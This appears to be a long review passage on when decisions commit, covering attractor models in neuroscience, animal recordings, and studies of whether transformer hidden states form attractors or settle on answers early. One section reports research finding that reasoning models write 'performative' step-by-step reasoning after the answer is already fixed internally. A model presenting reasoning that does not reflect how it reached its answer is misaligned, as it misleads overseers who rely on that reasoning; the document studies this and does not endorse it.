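The state stops changing at an attractor, so $x^3 - x = I$. With $I = 0.1$ the winning state is about 1.05, and with $I = 0.3$ it is about 1.13. Tripling the evidence raises the end state by only 8%. If the evidence then stops and $I$ returns to zero, both states move to 1 and the difference disappears.

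The time it takes to get there is much more informative. While $x$ is small, $x^3$ is negligible and the equation is roughly $dx/dt = x + I$. Starting from zero, its solution is $x(t) = I(e^t - 1)$, so the time to reach 0.5 is

$$t = \ln\left(1 + \frac{0.5}{I}\right)$$

This gives decision times of about 1.8 for the weaker evidence and 1.0 for the stronger, in arbitrary units. (Keeping the cubic term changes the first figure to 1.9 and hardly affects the second.) Pure accumulation, $dx/dt = I$, would take 5 and 1.7. Self-amplification speeds up both decisions and narrows the gap between them, though it remains large.

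| Evidence $I$ | Right attractor | Boundary between basins | Wrong attractor | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | −0.10 | −0.95 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.34 | −0.79 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | none | none | 0.7 |

As the evidence grows, the wrong attractor and the boundary move towards each other. They meet at $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$, where $x^3 - x$ reaches a local peak of $2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.385. Once the evidence exceeds this peak, only the right attractor is left.

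The equation also reproduces Wang's reversals. Suppose the state has settled at 1.05 and the evidence flips from 0.1 to −0.1. An attractor remains at 0.95, so the state moves back slightly but stays on the same side. Without noise, only a reversal beyond −0.385 would remove that attractor and move the state to the other side. In a model like this, answer commitment, the point after which a preference no longer changes, therefore depends on how strong the new evidence is.

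While the decision is forming, both the sign and the size of $x$ are informative. Once the state has settled, the sign still indicates the choice, but the size is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Wong and Wang warn that a one-variable description omits an early phase in which both populations change together, and that this phase accounts for much of the decision time, so the exact times shouldn't be taken too literally.

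### Where confidence could come from

People and monkeys can judge how sure they are of a choice, so if their brains decide this way, the information about confidence must come from something other than the end state.

Decision time is an obvious candidate for a measure of confidence. Weak evidence slows decisions, and at any given strength of evidence, errors tend to be slower than correct choices. For both reasons, a quick decision is more likely to be right. But a single decision time is only a rough guide. In Wang's simulations, decision times at low coherence varied widely from trial to trial even though the evidence was the same. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* (Li and Wang, 2021) also cites experiments in which reaction times could not fully account for people's confidence reports.

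Another source is the activity left in the losing population. If the network decides when one population reaches a fixed threshold, the winner's firing rate at that moment is about the same every time, but the loser's may be near zero after an easy decision and still fairly high after a close one.

Wei and Wang (2015), in *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system*, used this idea to explain an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and on some trials, while they waited to respond, the experimenters offered a third target that gave a small but certain reward. The monkeys chose it more often when the motion was weak or brief. Wei and Wang simulated the task with 2,560 neurons and defined confidence as the probability of turning down the safe option. Confidence rose along an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two populations'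 firing rates grew. The network usually kept a choice it had already settled into, but it often took the safe option if the two rates were still close.

This kind of confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy. When Wei and Wang delayed the offer from 575 to 925 milliseconds after the motion signal ended, the network took the safe option less often, but its accuracy barely changed. With no new evidence, the gap had widened only because the network was still settling. The model was also underconfident on easy and moderately difficult trials and overconfident on very difficult ones, as people often are.

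The monkeys may have chosen the safe option without assessing their own certainty. Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2017), in *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task*, reproduced the monkeys' behaviour and neural activity in the safe-option task with a network of discrete attractors. They see this as support for the view that the monkeys learned to associate particular stimuli with a third response.

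In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked six people to judge which way a striped patch was tilted and to rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They fitted a two-population network to each person's accuracy and average response times, without using the ratings. They then converted the difference between the two populations' activity at the moment of decision into ratings, choosing the conversion so that each rating was as common in the model as in the person's reports. Because they built in that match, it is not evidence for the model. But the networks also reproduced how each person's accuracy and response time changed with confidence, which the fit did not guarantee. People also responded faster after a high-confidence trial, and the networks reproduced this because their activity had not fully returned to rest when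 the next trial began.

Participants differed in how they converted the gap into a rating. One gave the highest rating even when the gap was small. Two people with equally informative signals could therefore differ in how well calibrated they were.

The gap between the populations is an imperfect measure of confidence. Li and Wang argue that the losing population's firing rate covers only a small range at the moment of decision, which limits the gap's sensitivity. It is also unclear how a brain circuit would calculate the absolute difference. They propose a second network of neurons that receive input from both populations and gradually tire as they fire. These neurons reach a high firing rate if the decision builds up quickly, before fatigue can slow them, but fatigue keeps their rate low if it builds up slowly. Their firing rate at the moment of decision therefore reflects how steeply the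 evidence mounted, whichever side won. In similar models, the monitoring population signals uncertainty instead.

Bitzer and colleagues go further and build confidence into the decision itself. Their Bayesian attractor model uses attractor dynamics as a set of expectations: one of the options is true, and it will probably stay true. At each step the model predicts the next observation $\hat{x}_t$, compares it with the actual observation $x_t$, and corrects its predicted decision state $\hat{z}_t$:

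$$\bar{z}_t = \hat{z}_t + K_t\,(x_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

The gain $K_t$ sets how much a surprise counts. The model also tracks uncertainty about the decision state, and it chooses an option when its confidence in that option passes a set bound. Confidence is therefore part of the choice process, so no other circuit has to recover it from leftover activity. The model uses a statistical filter instead of the simulated neurons in Wang's model, so it is less specific about how a brain would do this.

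Recordings suggest that information about accuracy survives until the choice. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reanalysed Steinemann, Stine and colleagues' recordings of neuron populations in the parietal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys responded as soon as they had decided. Shortly before the response, neurons associated with one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. A confidence signal based on that information would show the same behavioural patterns as human confidence.

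### When rats stop counting clicks

Wang's circuit predicts how the activity of a whole population of neurons should change during a decision. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, tested this by measuring those changes directly. Rats kept their noses in a central port while random clicks played from speakers on the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second. They got a drop of water if they then turned towards the side that had played more clicks. Probes in 12 rats recorded an average of 318 neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain.

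Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to find the equation that best explained the recorded activity:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{z}}{dt} = F(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u}) + \text{noise}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the state of the decision and $\mathbf{u}$ stands for the clicks. $F(\mathbf{z}, 0)$ is the self-driven part, which moves the state when no click is playing. $F(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u}) - F(\mathbf{z}, 0)$ is the extra push from a click. Random timing gave them plenty of data both on the effect of clicks and on the gaps between them. Two dimensions were enough to describe the state.

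At first, the clicks caused most of the state's movement, and the self-driven part of that movement was weak in every direction. Later, the state became largely insensitive to clicks and moved on its own, almost at right angles to the direction the clicks had pushed it.

The older attractor models fitted these data less well because their self-driven dynamics matter from the start. In Wang's circuit, the evidence pushes the state along a narrow channel with an attractor at each end, and the network's own dynamics keep it in the channel. In the rats, the early states of individual trials spread out over the plane instead of staying near a line. Another earlier model allows the state to turn, but too soon, because its self-driven dynamics become strong as soon as the state leaves the line. Luo and colleagues fitted a restricted version of their equation that could express only the older models,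 and the unrestricted version matched the neurons' average activity better across 27 sessions. This result counts against the older models' geometry more than against their general idea, since the decision still ended in dynamics that no longer depended much on the input.

Next, they looked for when the switch happened on individual trials. They used a modified drift-diffusion model in which the total stops responding to clicks when it reaches a threshold, and the neural activity representing the total changes its pattern at the same moment. Fitting this model gave an estimated commitment time for each trial with a detectable switch. These times varied widely, and some came a second or more before the rat moved.

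If the estimates are right, clicks should influence the rat's choice only before the commitment time, because the rat then stops weighing the evidence. Luo and colleagues measured the influence of clicks at each moment relative to the estimated time, using 9,397 trials on which the commitment came well after the clicks began and well before they ended. The influence dropped abruptly to zero at the estimated time.

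When they lined up the trials by the start of the clicks instead, the drop became a smooth curve. The rats committed at different times on different trials, so averaging made a sudden event look gradual. The same averaging can also smooth out sharp bends in the neural activity.

The method detected a commitment time on only 35% of trials. Detection was more common when the evidence was strong, and accuracy was lower on trials without a detected time, as expected if the clicks sometimes ended before the rats had decided. Even so, the result establishes sudden commitment on only a minority of trials and doesn't show whether it happened on the others.

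### Evidence after the commitment

The commitment model can't show whether the brain keeps a record of the evidence after the switch, because it holds the total fixed at the threshold. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence. Two monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one by one to either of two targets and guessed which target would end up with more. The experimenters could calculate the strength of the evidence after every jump. They estimated that the monkey committed 280 milliseconds before it moved, based on its usual reaction time. This method is cruder than the test Luo and colleagues used.

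Before that point, one of the main patterns of activity across the recorded neurons had a correlation of 0.92 with the evidence. After it, the same pattern showed which target the monkey had chosen but no longer distinguished easy trials from ambiguous or misleading ones. An attractor network would produce this result, but smaller patterns, or parts of the brain that the electrodes didn't reach, could still have carried information about the evidence.

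The shape of a basin could also reflect confidence. In the worked equation, tripling the evidence $I$ from 0.1 to 0.3 barely moves the right-hand attractor but makes it more stable for as long as the input lasts. The rate at which a small disturbance dies away, $3x^2 - 1$, rises from 2.3 to 2.8, and the distance to the boundary grows from 1.15 to 1.46.

*Attractor dynamics reflect decision confidence in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2023) reports such a pattern in two monkeys that accepted or rejected offers of rewards differing in size and delay. The monkeys were consistent about very good and very bad offers and less consistent about those in between. The basins around each decision's neural pattern were steeper for offers that led to consistent choices. The dynamics also predicted how quickly the monkeys responded, according to Medical Xpress (2023), which describes the findings as preliminary.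 The researchers treated consistency as a sign of confidence. But an offer has no right answer, so these data can't show whether the monkeys' confidence was calibrated.

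## Whether a transformer has attractors

An attractor network such as Wang's circuit applies one rule to its own state repeatedly until it settles. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the pass ends after a fixed number of layers even if the hidden state is still changing. The same network does run repeatedly when it generates text, but each run adds a token to the input. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes the path of a single token's hidden state through the layers from the path of the newest token's hidden state, at a fixed layer, as the text grows.

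### What would count as an attractor

On either path, an attractor must draw in states from different starting points and bring them back after small disturbances. Within one pass, the hidden states for different wordings of a question should become more similar from layer to layer, and if an experimenter shifts a state at one layer, it should return to its original course before the output. During generation, different openings should lead to the same answer, and the model should still reach that answer after someone changes a token or a hidden state partway through.

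The number of layers limits how much a hidden state can recover from a small displacement. Each layer adds an update to the state, which multiplies the displacement by $1+s$, where $s$ is the slope of the update in the direction of the displacement. If the update opposes the displacement, $s$ is negative and the displacement shrinks. If $s$ were −0.1 at every layer, 28% of the displacement would remain after 12 layers and 2% after 36.

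But Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) point out in *Hallucination Basins* that if every layer shrank every displacement, all inputs would end up in nearly the same state. A model that chooses between answers would have to pull states together inside a basin and push them apart at its boundary. A model could also converge to a single point and still give a graded answer. In the one-variable equation, strong evidence left only one attractor, which moved smoothly as the evidence changed.

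Convergence is easiest to find in models that reuse the same layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studies Huginn, a language model that starts from a random state and runs one block of layers repeatedly. Its hidden states tend towards fixed points. Some tokens converge in fewer repetitions than others, and a later token can converge before an earlier one. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents a model designed to reach a fixed point, in which a large network proposes an output and a smaller one refines it until it stops changing. But Huginn receives its input again at every repetition, so its fixed points could vary smoothly with the question.

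Mathematical work on simplified transformers gives no general answer to whether transformers have attractors. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, shows that repeated attention mainly draws all the tokens' vectors into agreement. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds many fixed points in which the tokens form clusters, and a large enough disturbance can move the system between them. Both results concern how alike the tokens become, not whether the model settles on an answer. On text generation, *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) proves that the long-run statistics of any given transformer's text converge if the temperature is high enough. It also constructs a one-layer transformer whose token frequencies never converge at a temperature of 1.

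### Pushing hidden states off course

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) directly tested whether hidden states recover from being displaced in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model with 32 layers. They moved hidden states to new positions at various layers and followed them through the next few layers. States displaced in the early layers drifted back towards their original positions. In later layers the displaced states also moved systematically, but they didn't return. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result as preliminary.

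This is the opposite of what we would expect from an attractor that holds an answer. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) applied the output matrix to the intermediate states of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. If the right answer ever became the top candidate, it first did so between layers 20 and 28. The early pull may help keep the processing of the text on course, but it acts well before this method can detect an answer.

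Jaca and colleagues made small random changes to the vectors of a prompt, then let the model continue without randomness in decoding. Paths that began close together separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. Attention and feed-forward steps amplified the disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections, which carry the old state forward, damped them. This counts against simple convergence, but two texts can differ in nearly every word and still give the same answer. Jaca and colleagues also cite a case that looks more like an attractor, in which language models repeatedly paraphrased text and fell into cycles.

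### Teaching a model invented facts

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) make the most detailed case for attractors in an ordinary transformer. They trained the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B on roughly 1,600 invented entities with names such as E000836, each paired with a random five-digit code. The model could not have seen these pairings before, so a right answer had to come from this training or from the prompt.

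They left the original weights alone and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Different adapters changed which positions attention copies from, what it copies, the feed-forward steps, or all of these. One version of the training used the same wording for every question, and another varied the wording across 53 templates. The table gives the results for the varied training.

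| What the adapter changed | Recalled the learned code | Read a code given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention looks | 12% | 95% |
| What attention copies | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward steps | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights create lasting basins for learned facts, while the prompt steers the state only while it is present. The table shows that facts stored in the feed-forward steps survive a change of wording and can override the prompt. A basin would have this effect, but so might any strongly learned association.

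The closest they came to testing recovery was adding random noise to the input vectors for 30 entities while the model wrote each digit. They express the noise as a percentage of a vector's length but apply it to each of 2,048 coordinates, so at "1%" the total noise is about 45% as long as the vector. At that level, the feed-forward adapter with varied training made errors on about 6% of trials, and the one with uniform training on about 91%. At twice that level, the first adapter also failed almost every time. Varied training made recall more robust, but the test measured whether the answer was right, and an answer can stay right even if the hidden state doesn't return to its old path.

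### Distance to the nearest basin

To locate the basins, Liang and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states for each learned entity over several wordings. If $m_i$ is the resulting centre for entity $i$, the distance from a new hidden state $h$ to the nearest basin is

$$\delta = \min_i \lVert h - m_i \rVert$$

They measured it just before the first digit and compared it with the entropy of the model's output over the ten digits, $-\sum_d p_d \log_2 p_d$. Entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one digit all the probability and 3.3 bits when it spreads the probability evenly.

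| Question about | Right answers | Distance to nearest basin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned entity | 100% | 22 | 0.00 |
| A learned entity, new wording | 100% | 35 | 0.00 |
| A learned entity, with a conflicting code in the prompt | 32% | 102 | 0.11 |
| An unknown entity | 0% | 133 | 0.38 |
| An unknown entity, with its code in the prompt | 0% | 150 | 0.49 |

Distance separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.968 for entropy. An entropy cutoff strict enough to catch every invented code for an unknown entity would also reject 99.5% of the right answers about learned entities, while a distance cutoff that caught them all would reject none. Liang and colleagues conclude that the output layer erases information about what the model has learned.

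"Erases" is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.968 means the output still contains most of the information about which answers are right. The 99.5% figure depends on the most confident errors, since about 13% of the invented codes had an entropy near zero. The output layer may also not be the only place where information is lost. With a differently trained adapter, the distances separated learned from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but the AUROC had fallen to 0.725 by layer 36, before the output layer.

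The distance measure also looked perfect on real facts. The original model, without an adapter, answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents correctly, and distance gave an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.622 for entropy. But Liang and colleagues built the centres only from questions the model had answered correctly, so only the right answers had a centre made partly from their own hidden states. When they used only the centres for capitals, the AUROC was 0.171 for languages and 0.528 for continents, so a short distance no longer indicated a right answer.

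Their tests on trivia questions give better evidence that hidden states contain information missing from the output. Among answers with an entropy below 0.1, entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.75. The comparison is somewhat unfair to entropy, because selecting only low-entropy answers leaves it little room to vary, but the probe still found information about errors in the hidden states when all the outputs looked confident.

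It is less clear that basins explain the model's definite answers. According to Liang and colleagues, the model invents codes for unknown entities because no basin exists to guide it. But when they tracked 60 such queries as the model wrote the digits, 31 ended up in a learned entity's basin and 29 wandered without settling. Entropy averaged 0.16 bits for the queries that ended up in a basin and 0.44 bits for those that didn't, still far below the 3.3 bits of an even guess. The model could therefore produce a fairly confident answer without settling into any basin they had identified.

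Other results weaken the link further. Only 9 of 100 unknown queries were heading into a basin, judging by distances before the first digit. When an invented code matched a learned one, it belonged to the nearest entity only about 16% of the time. When the prompt contained a conflicting code, the nearest basin centre was the entity's own in 96% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 32%.

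Perfect recall doesn't seem to require well-separated basins. The feed-forward adapter trained uniformly on all 1,600 entities recalled every code it was tested on in the familiar wording, but distance to the nearest centre did not distinguish learned entities from unknown ones (AUROC 0.43).

### One prompt, two continuations

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for basins in generation by sampling 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. Of these prompts, 27 were split, meaning that at least two continuations were right and at least two were wrong. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw 3 times and gave a wrong answer, such as Yangon, 17 times.

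The right and wrong runs had identical output distributions before the first generated token because the same prompt goes through the same computation every time. They nearly always diverged immediately after that token because sampling drew different tokens, so the model was then continuing different texts. Akarlar interprets the divergence as a fall into one of two basins, but sampling is enough to explain why it was sudden. The preference before it looks graded, since the number of right continuations of the split prompts ranged from 2 to 15 out of 20.

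Akarlar then tried to move runs from one outcome to the other by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another. Each patch replaced the state at one layer, just after the first generated token, and the model continued from there. At the most effective layer, a state from a wrong run turned 87.5% of right runs wrong. A state from a right run corrected only 33.3% of wrong runs, even at the best layer. Akarlar concludes that the basin for a wrong answer is easy to enter and hard to leave.

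Base rates could produce the same asymmetry. When Akarlar reran the prompts without a patch, only 10.4% of the outputs were right, so up to 89.6% were wrong. Suppose a patch carries no information and only disrupts the run, so the model in effect answers afresh. Right runs would then turn wrong up to 89.6% of the time, and wrong runs would turn right 10.4% of the time. This would be a bigger asymmetry than Akarlar found.

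The true base rate for wrong answers is somewhat lower, because some outputs were neither right nor wrong. These were about 13% of the original continuations of the split prompts. If they were equally common in the reruns, about 77% of the reruns were wrong, which is still above the average corruption rate of 68.5% across all layers. Compared with these base rates, patching corrected runs more than it corrupted them, because patching at the best layer tripled the rate of right answers.

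However, the reruns may not be the right comparison for corruption. A right run has already produced a suitable first token, and if that token stays in the text, the run should be more likely to end correctly than a fresh attempt. Patching one right run with a state from another would show how much damage patching does by itself, but all of Akarlar's patching controls started from wrong runs. The corruption could be real, but the 87.5% isn't enough to establish it.

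The numbers are also noisy. Each rate comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, and Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers without correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction rate averaged 16.0% across layers, not far above the 10.4% for unpatched reruns. The same patch at layer 20 corrupted 87.5% of correct runs in one series and 58.3% in another. Patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, which is consistent with a state having to escape a basin, but each extra patch also supplies more information about the right continuation.

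### Stable wrong answers

Cherukuri and Varshney define a "hallucination basin" without reference to any particular fact. Its centre at each layer, $\mu_\ell$, is the average hidden state for uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". Inside the basin, later layers trap the state and the output no longer depends on the prompt. They prove that if every layer shrinks the distance to the centre by at least a factor $\alpha$ below 1, a state that enters within a radius $r$ at layer $\ell_1$ stays trapped:

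$$\lVert h_\ell - \mu_\ell \rVert \le \alpha^{\ell-\ell_1}\, r$$

The proof doesn't show that the layers of a real model shrink distances in this way. In their main experiment, Cherukuri and Varshney tested whether the positions of hidden states separate factual from hallucinated answers. They report a basin in 15 of 24 model-dataset pairs. On one set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.98 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.57 for one with 8 billion. On another dataset, the separation was already perfect at layer 1 of the smaller model, which suggests that the two kinds of text differed in some superficial way.

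Separation is a much weaker property than attraction, because two groups of states can lie far apart without either group drawing other states towards it. Cherukuri and Varshney also moved factual states towards the centre of the hallucinated ones, and a classifier trained to tell the groups apart then rated the moved states as more likely to be hallucinations. That would happen with any two separable groups.

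A wrong answer can be stable. For example, a system that updates a number by the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 1$ settles at 2 from any starting point, because each step halves its distance from 2. If the correct value is 3, the system still returns to 2 after a disturbance, just as reliably as it would if 2 were correct. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, uses a more general feedback model to make the same point and asks whether some confident errors of language models are stable in the same way.

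Okutomi measured how sensitive the hidden states of three open models were to small disturbances. Confident errors were not consistently more sensitive than confident right answers, as they should have been if they were fragile. Checking whether an answer survives small disturbances may therefore miss some of the worst errors. Okutomi does not take the result as proof of attractors. The hidden states might resist disturbance because the signal in them is strong, or the model might have compressed away the difference between the true answer and the false one.

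A follow-up paper, *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026), found that prompts asking the models to criticise themselves made their hidden states less sensitive across layers. This lower sensitivity did not imply better calibration, which depends on the confidence attached to an answer and not on how stable the answer is.

### A comparison with the cortex

After an attractor network commits, its own activity should sustain its state. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a preprint from October 2026, looked for this in recordings from animals and in five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It describes both with the same equation:

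$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ is the input, $A$ describes how the current state affects the next one, and $B$ describes the effect of the input. For the brain recordings, the input came from the task, such as the value of an offer. For the models, which processed statements that required combining two facts, the state was the hidden state at one layer, followed from token to token, and the input was the vectors of the tokens themselves. The table shows how much of the variation in the next state the input alone explained, and how much adding the current state increased that share.

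| System | Input alone | Added by the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Five language models | 0.48–0.56 | 0.26–0.33 |

By this measure, the animals' brain activity was mostly self-driven, while the input explained more of the models' activity than their own state added. But the classification depends on how the input is described, and the analysis used eight numbers per step for the models' input and two for the animals'. In the preprint's re-analysis of two of the models with only two numbers, the input's share fell to about 0.2 and both models were classified as self-driven. With eight numbers for both the models and the rats, the original difference remained.

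The preprint also measured persistence, using the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which is the factor by which the slowest-fading disturbance shrinks at each step. A value closer to 1 means the state lasts longer. In the recordings by Luo and colleagues, the value rose from about 0.90 before the rats committed to about 0.93 afterwards. With steps of 25 milliseconds, a disturbance would take about 240 milliseconds to halve instead of 165, though the preprint describes the direction of the change as more reliable than these exact values. This confirms part of the transition Luo and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that the rats' brains settled into an attractor, because a strong pull towards a fixed point would make disturbances fade faster.

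The language models showed no significant rise in persistence around the answer in any of 54 tests across generated tokens. This is weak evidence that they lack attractors, because the typical rise in the rats was 0.016 and the models' confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, so the tests could neither detect nor exclude an effect of that size. The tasks also differed in that a rat has to hold its choice until it moves, while a model doesn't have to hold its answer after writing it.

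In a separate experiment in the preprint, small networks of six designs learned the same task, judging which side had produced more clicks, and all reached about the same accuracy. Three designs were recurrent (they fed their own state back in), and three were feedforward, including a transformer. When there was a delay between the last click and the response, persistence rose more at commitment in all three recurrent designs than in any feedforward one. Without the delay, the rise was still larger in the recurrent networks as a group, but only one recurrent design showed a larger rise than every feedforward design. These networks did not generate text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a language model feeds its own words back in, especially if it reasons at length before it answers.

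## When a model settles on its answer

A language model's preference for an answer can change from layer to layer within a single forward pass and from token to token as the text grows. Answer commitment can occur at any point in either process. To find it, researchers need to measure the model's preference before the answer appears.

### Across the layers

Normally the output matrix $W_U$ acts only on the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same matrix to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at every layer:

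$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The top-ranked token at each layer is the one the model would predict if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model given "A B C A B". The natural continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. One weakness of the method is that intermediate hidden states may not be in the right format for the output matrix. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translation step, trained separately for each layer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses both lenses to look for signs that an answer is correct.

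*PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, so a model has not necessarily settled on its final answer at the layer where that answer first ranks top. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) therefore records the last layer at which the final token's rank crosses a given threshold. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question against each other, so unrelated words don't affect the result.

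In the models tested so far, the final answer tends to appear in the later layers, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) checks whether each layer's top three tokens include the model's final preferred token in two models that take speech as input. In Kimi-Audio, the top three never included it before layer 19, but the rate rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21.

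Kimi-Audio may already hold the answer in a form the logit lens can't read, then convert it into the output format around layer 21, which would make its curve look like a sudden decision. The timing somewhat supports this explanation. If the model settled through a competition between attractors, weak evidence would slow the competition, so different questions should settle at different depths and the average should rise smoothly. A sharp rise in the average suggests that most questions go through the same step at the same layer.

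### A log-odds measure for written reasoning

For the slower clock, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define a measure for questions with two possible answers. After each token, they take the text so far, $\xi$, and compute how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation, adding up the probabilities of all accepted wordings. The measure is the log-odds of the two answers:

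$$\delta(\xi) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(\delta)$ converts the decision variable $\delta$ into the probability of "yes" when only the two answers count. The threshold is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the text. The commitment time is the earliest point before the onset at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which its sign never changes. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

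They tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, mainly by asking whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict. In variants, they reworded the prompt, replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative", or asked which of two sums was larger. They also ran a replication with tighter control of the output format.

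| Task | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead in stricter run | Mean changes of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Even or odd, reworded | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative"/"negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Comparing two sums | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

(The sign changes come from the main run.)

The preference therefore settled before the verdict, but a few long leads raise the averages. The median lead in the even-or-odd tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens. The template also makes the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict. The verdict only restates that line, so a lead of four tokens may cover little more than the gap between the two lines. The comparison task is more interesting because the model settled about five tokens into its response, although one can often guess which of two sums is larger by looking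 at the numbers.

The model sometimes committed to wrong answers. It got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in eight of those it had committed to its answer an average of 19 tokens before writing it. Just before the verdict, $\delta$ had an average size of 6.2 in these eight cases, against 13.8 when the model was right. The size of the log-odds may therefore have carried some information about correctness, though eight cases are few. The log-odds were also badly calibrated, since 6.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.998.

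Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect commitment as it happened, with a rule that fired once $\delta$ reached 2 in either direction and had kept its sign over the last three tokens. In the even-or-odd tasks, the rule fired almost immediately and matched the eventual answer only 51% or 52% of the time, which is about chance. The model later reversed many of these strong early preferences. In the stricter run, rules tuned on some responses predicted the answers of others with at least 89% accuracy, but they could fire only after a set fraction of the response had passed.

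They then pushed the hidden states at layer 24 along a direction associated with $\delta$. The strongest push moved $\delta$ by an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, but $\delta$ was on average about 2.6 away from zero. The preferred answer flipped in 1.6% of cases, and none of the final answers changed. The push was too weak to test whether the model's commitment resists disturbance.

### Writing on after the answer has settled

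Larger models can write hundreds of words of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They stopped the reasoning at various points and forced the model to choose an option. They also trained probes to predict the final answer, and had another model judge from the text so far whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

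On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, both the probes and the forced answers accurately matched the final answer from the start. The model reading the text could identify that answer only later. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

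On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, so the written reasoning seemed to help produce the answer. Some of the hesitation on the easier questions also reflected real uncertainty, since DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation about twice as often per step in responses where the probe's confidence wasn't high throughout.

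Reasoning can be worse when the answer is fixed from the start. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) forced answers at 11 points in each piece of reasoning and measured how often they matched the final one. On commonsense questions, reasoning contained 0.47 logical flaws on average when agreement did not clearly rise as the reasoning went on, compared with 0.17 when it did. The difference was much smaller on GPQA, with 2.78 flaws compared with 2.50.

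In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent run by gpt-oss-20b chose its actions. The agent moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It reasoned before every move. At up to 80 points in that reasoning, they forced it to choose up, down, left or right and recorded the four probabilities. They define commitment as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changes.

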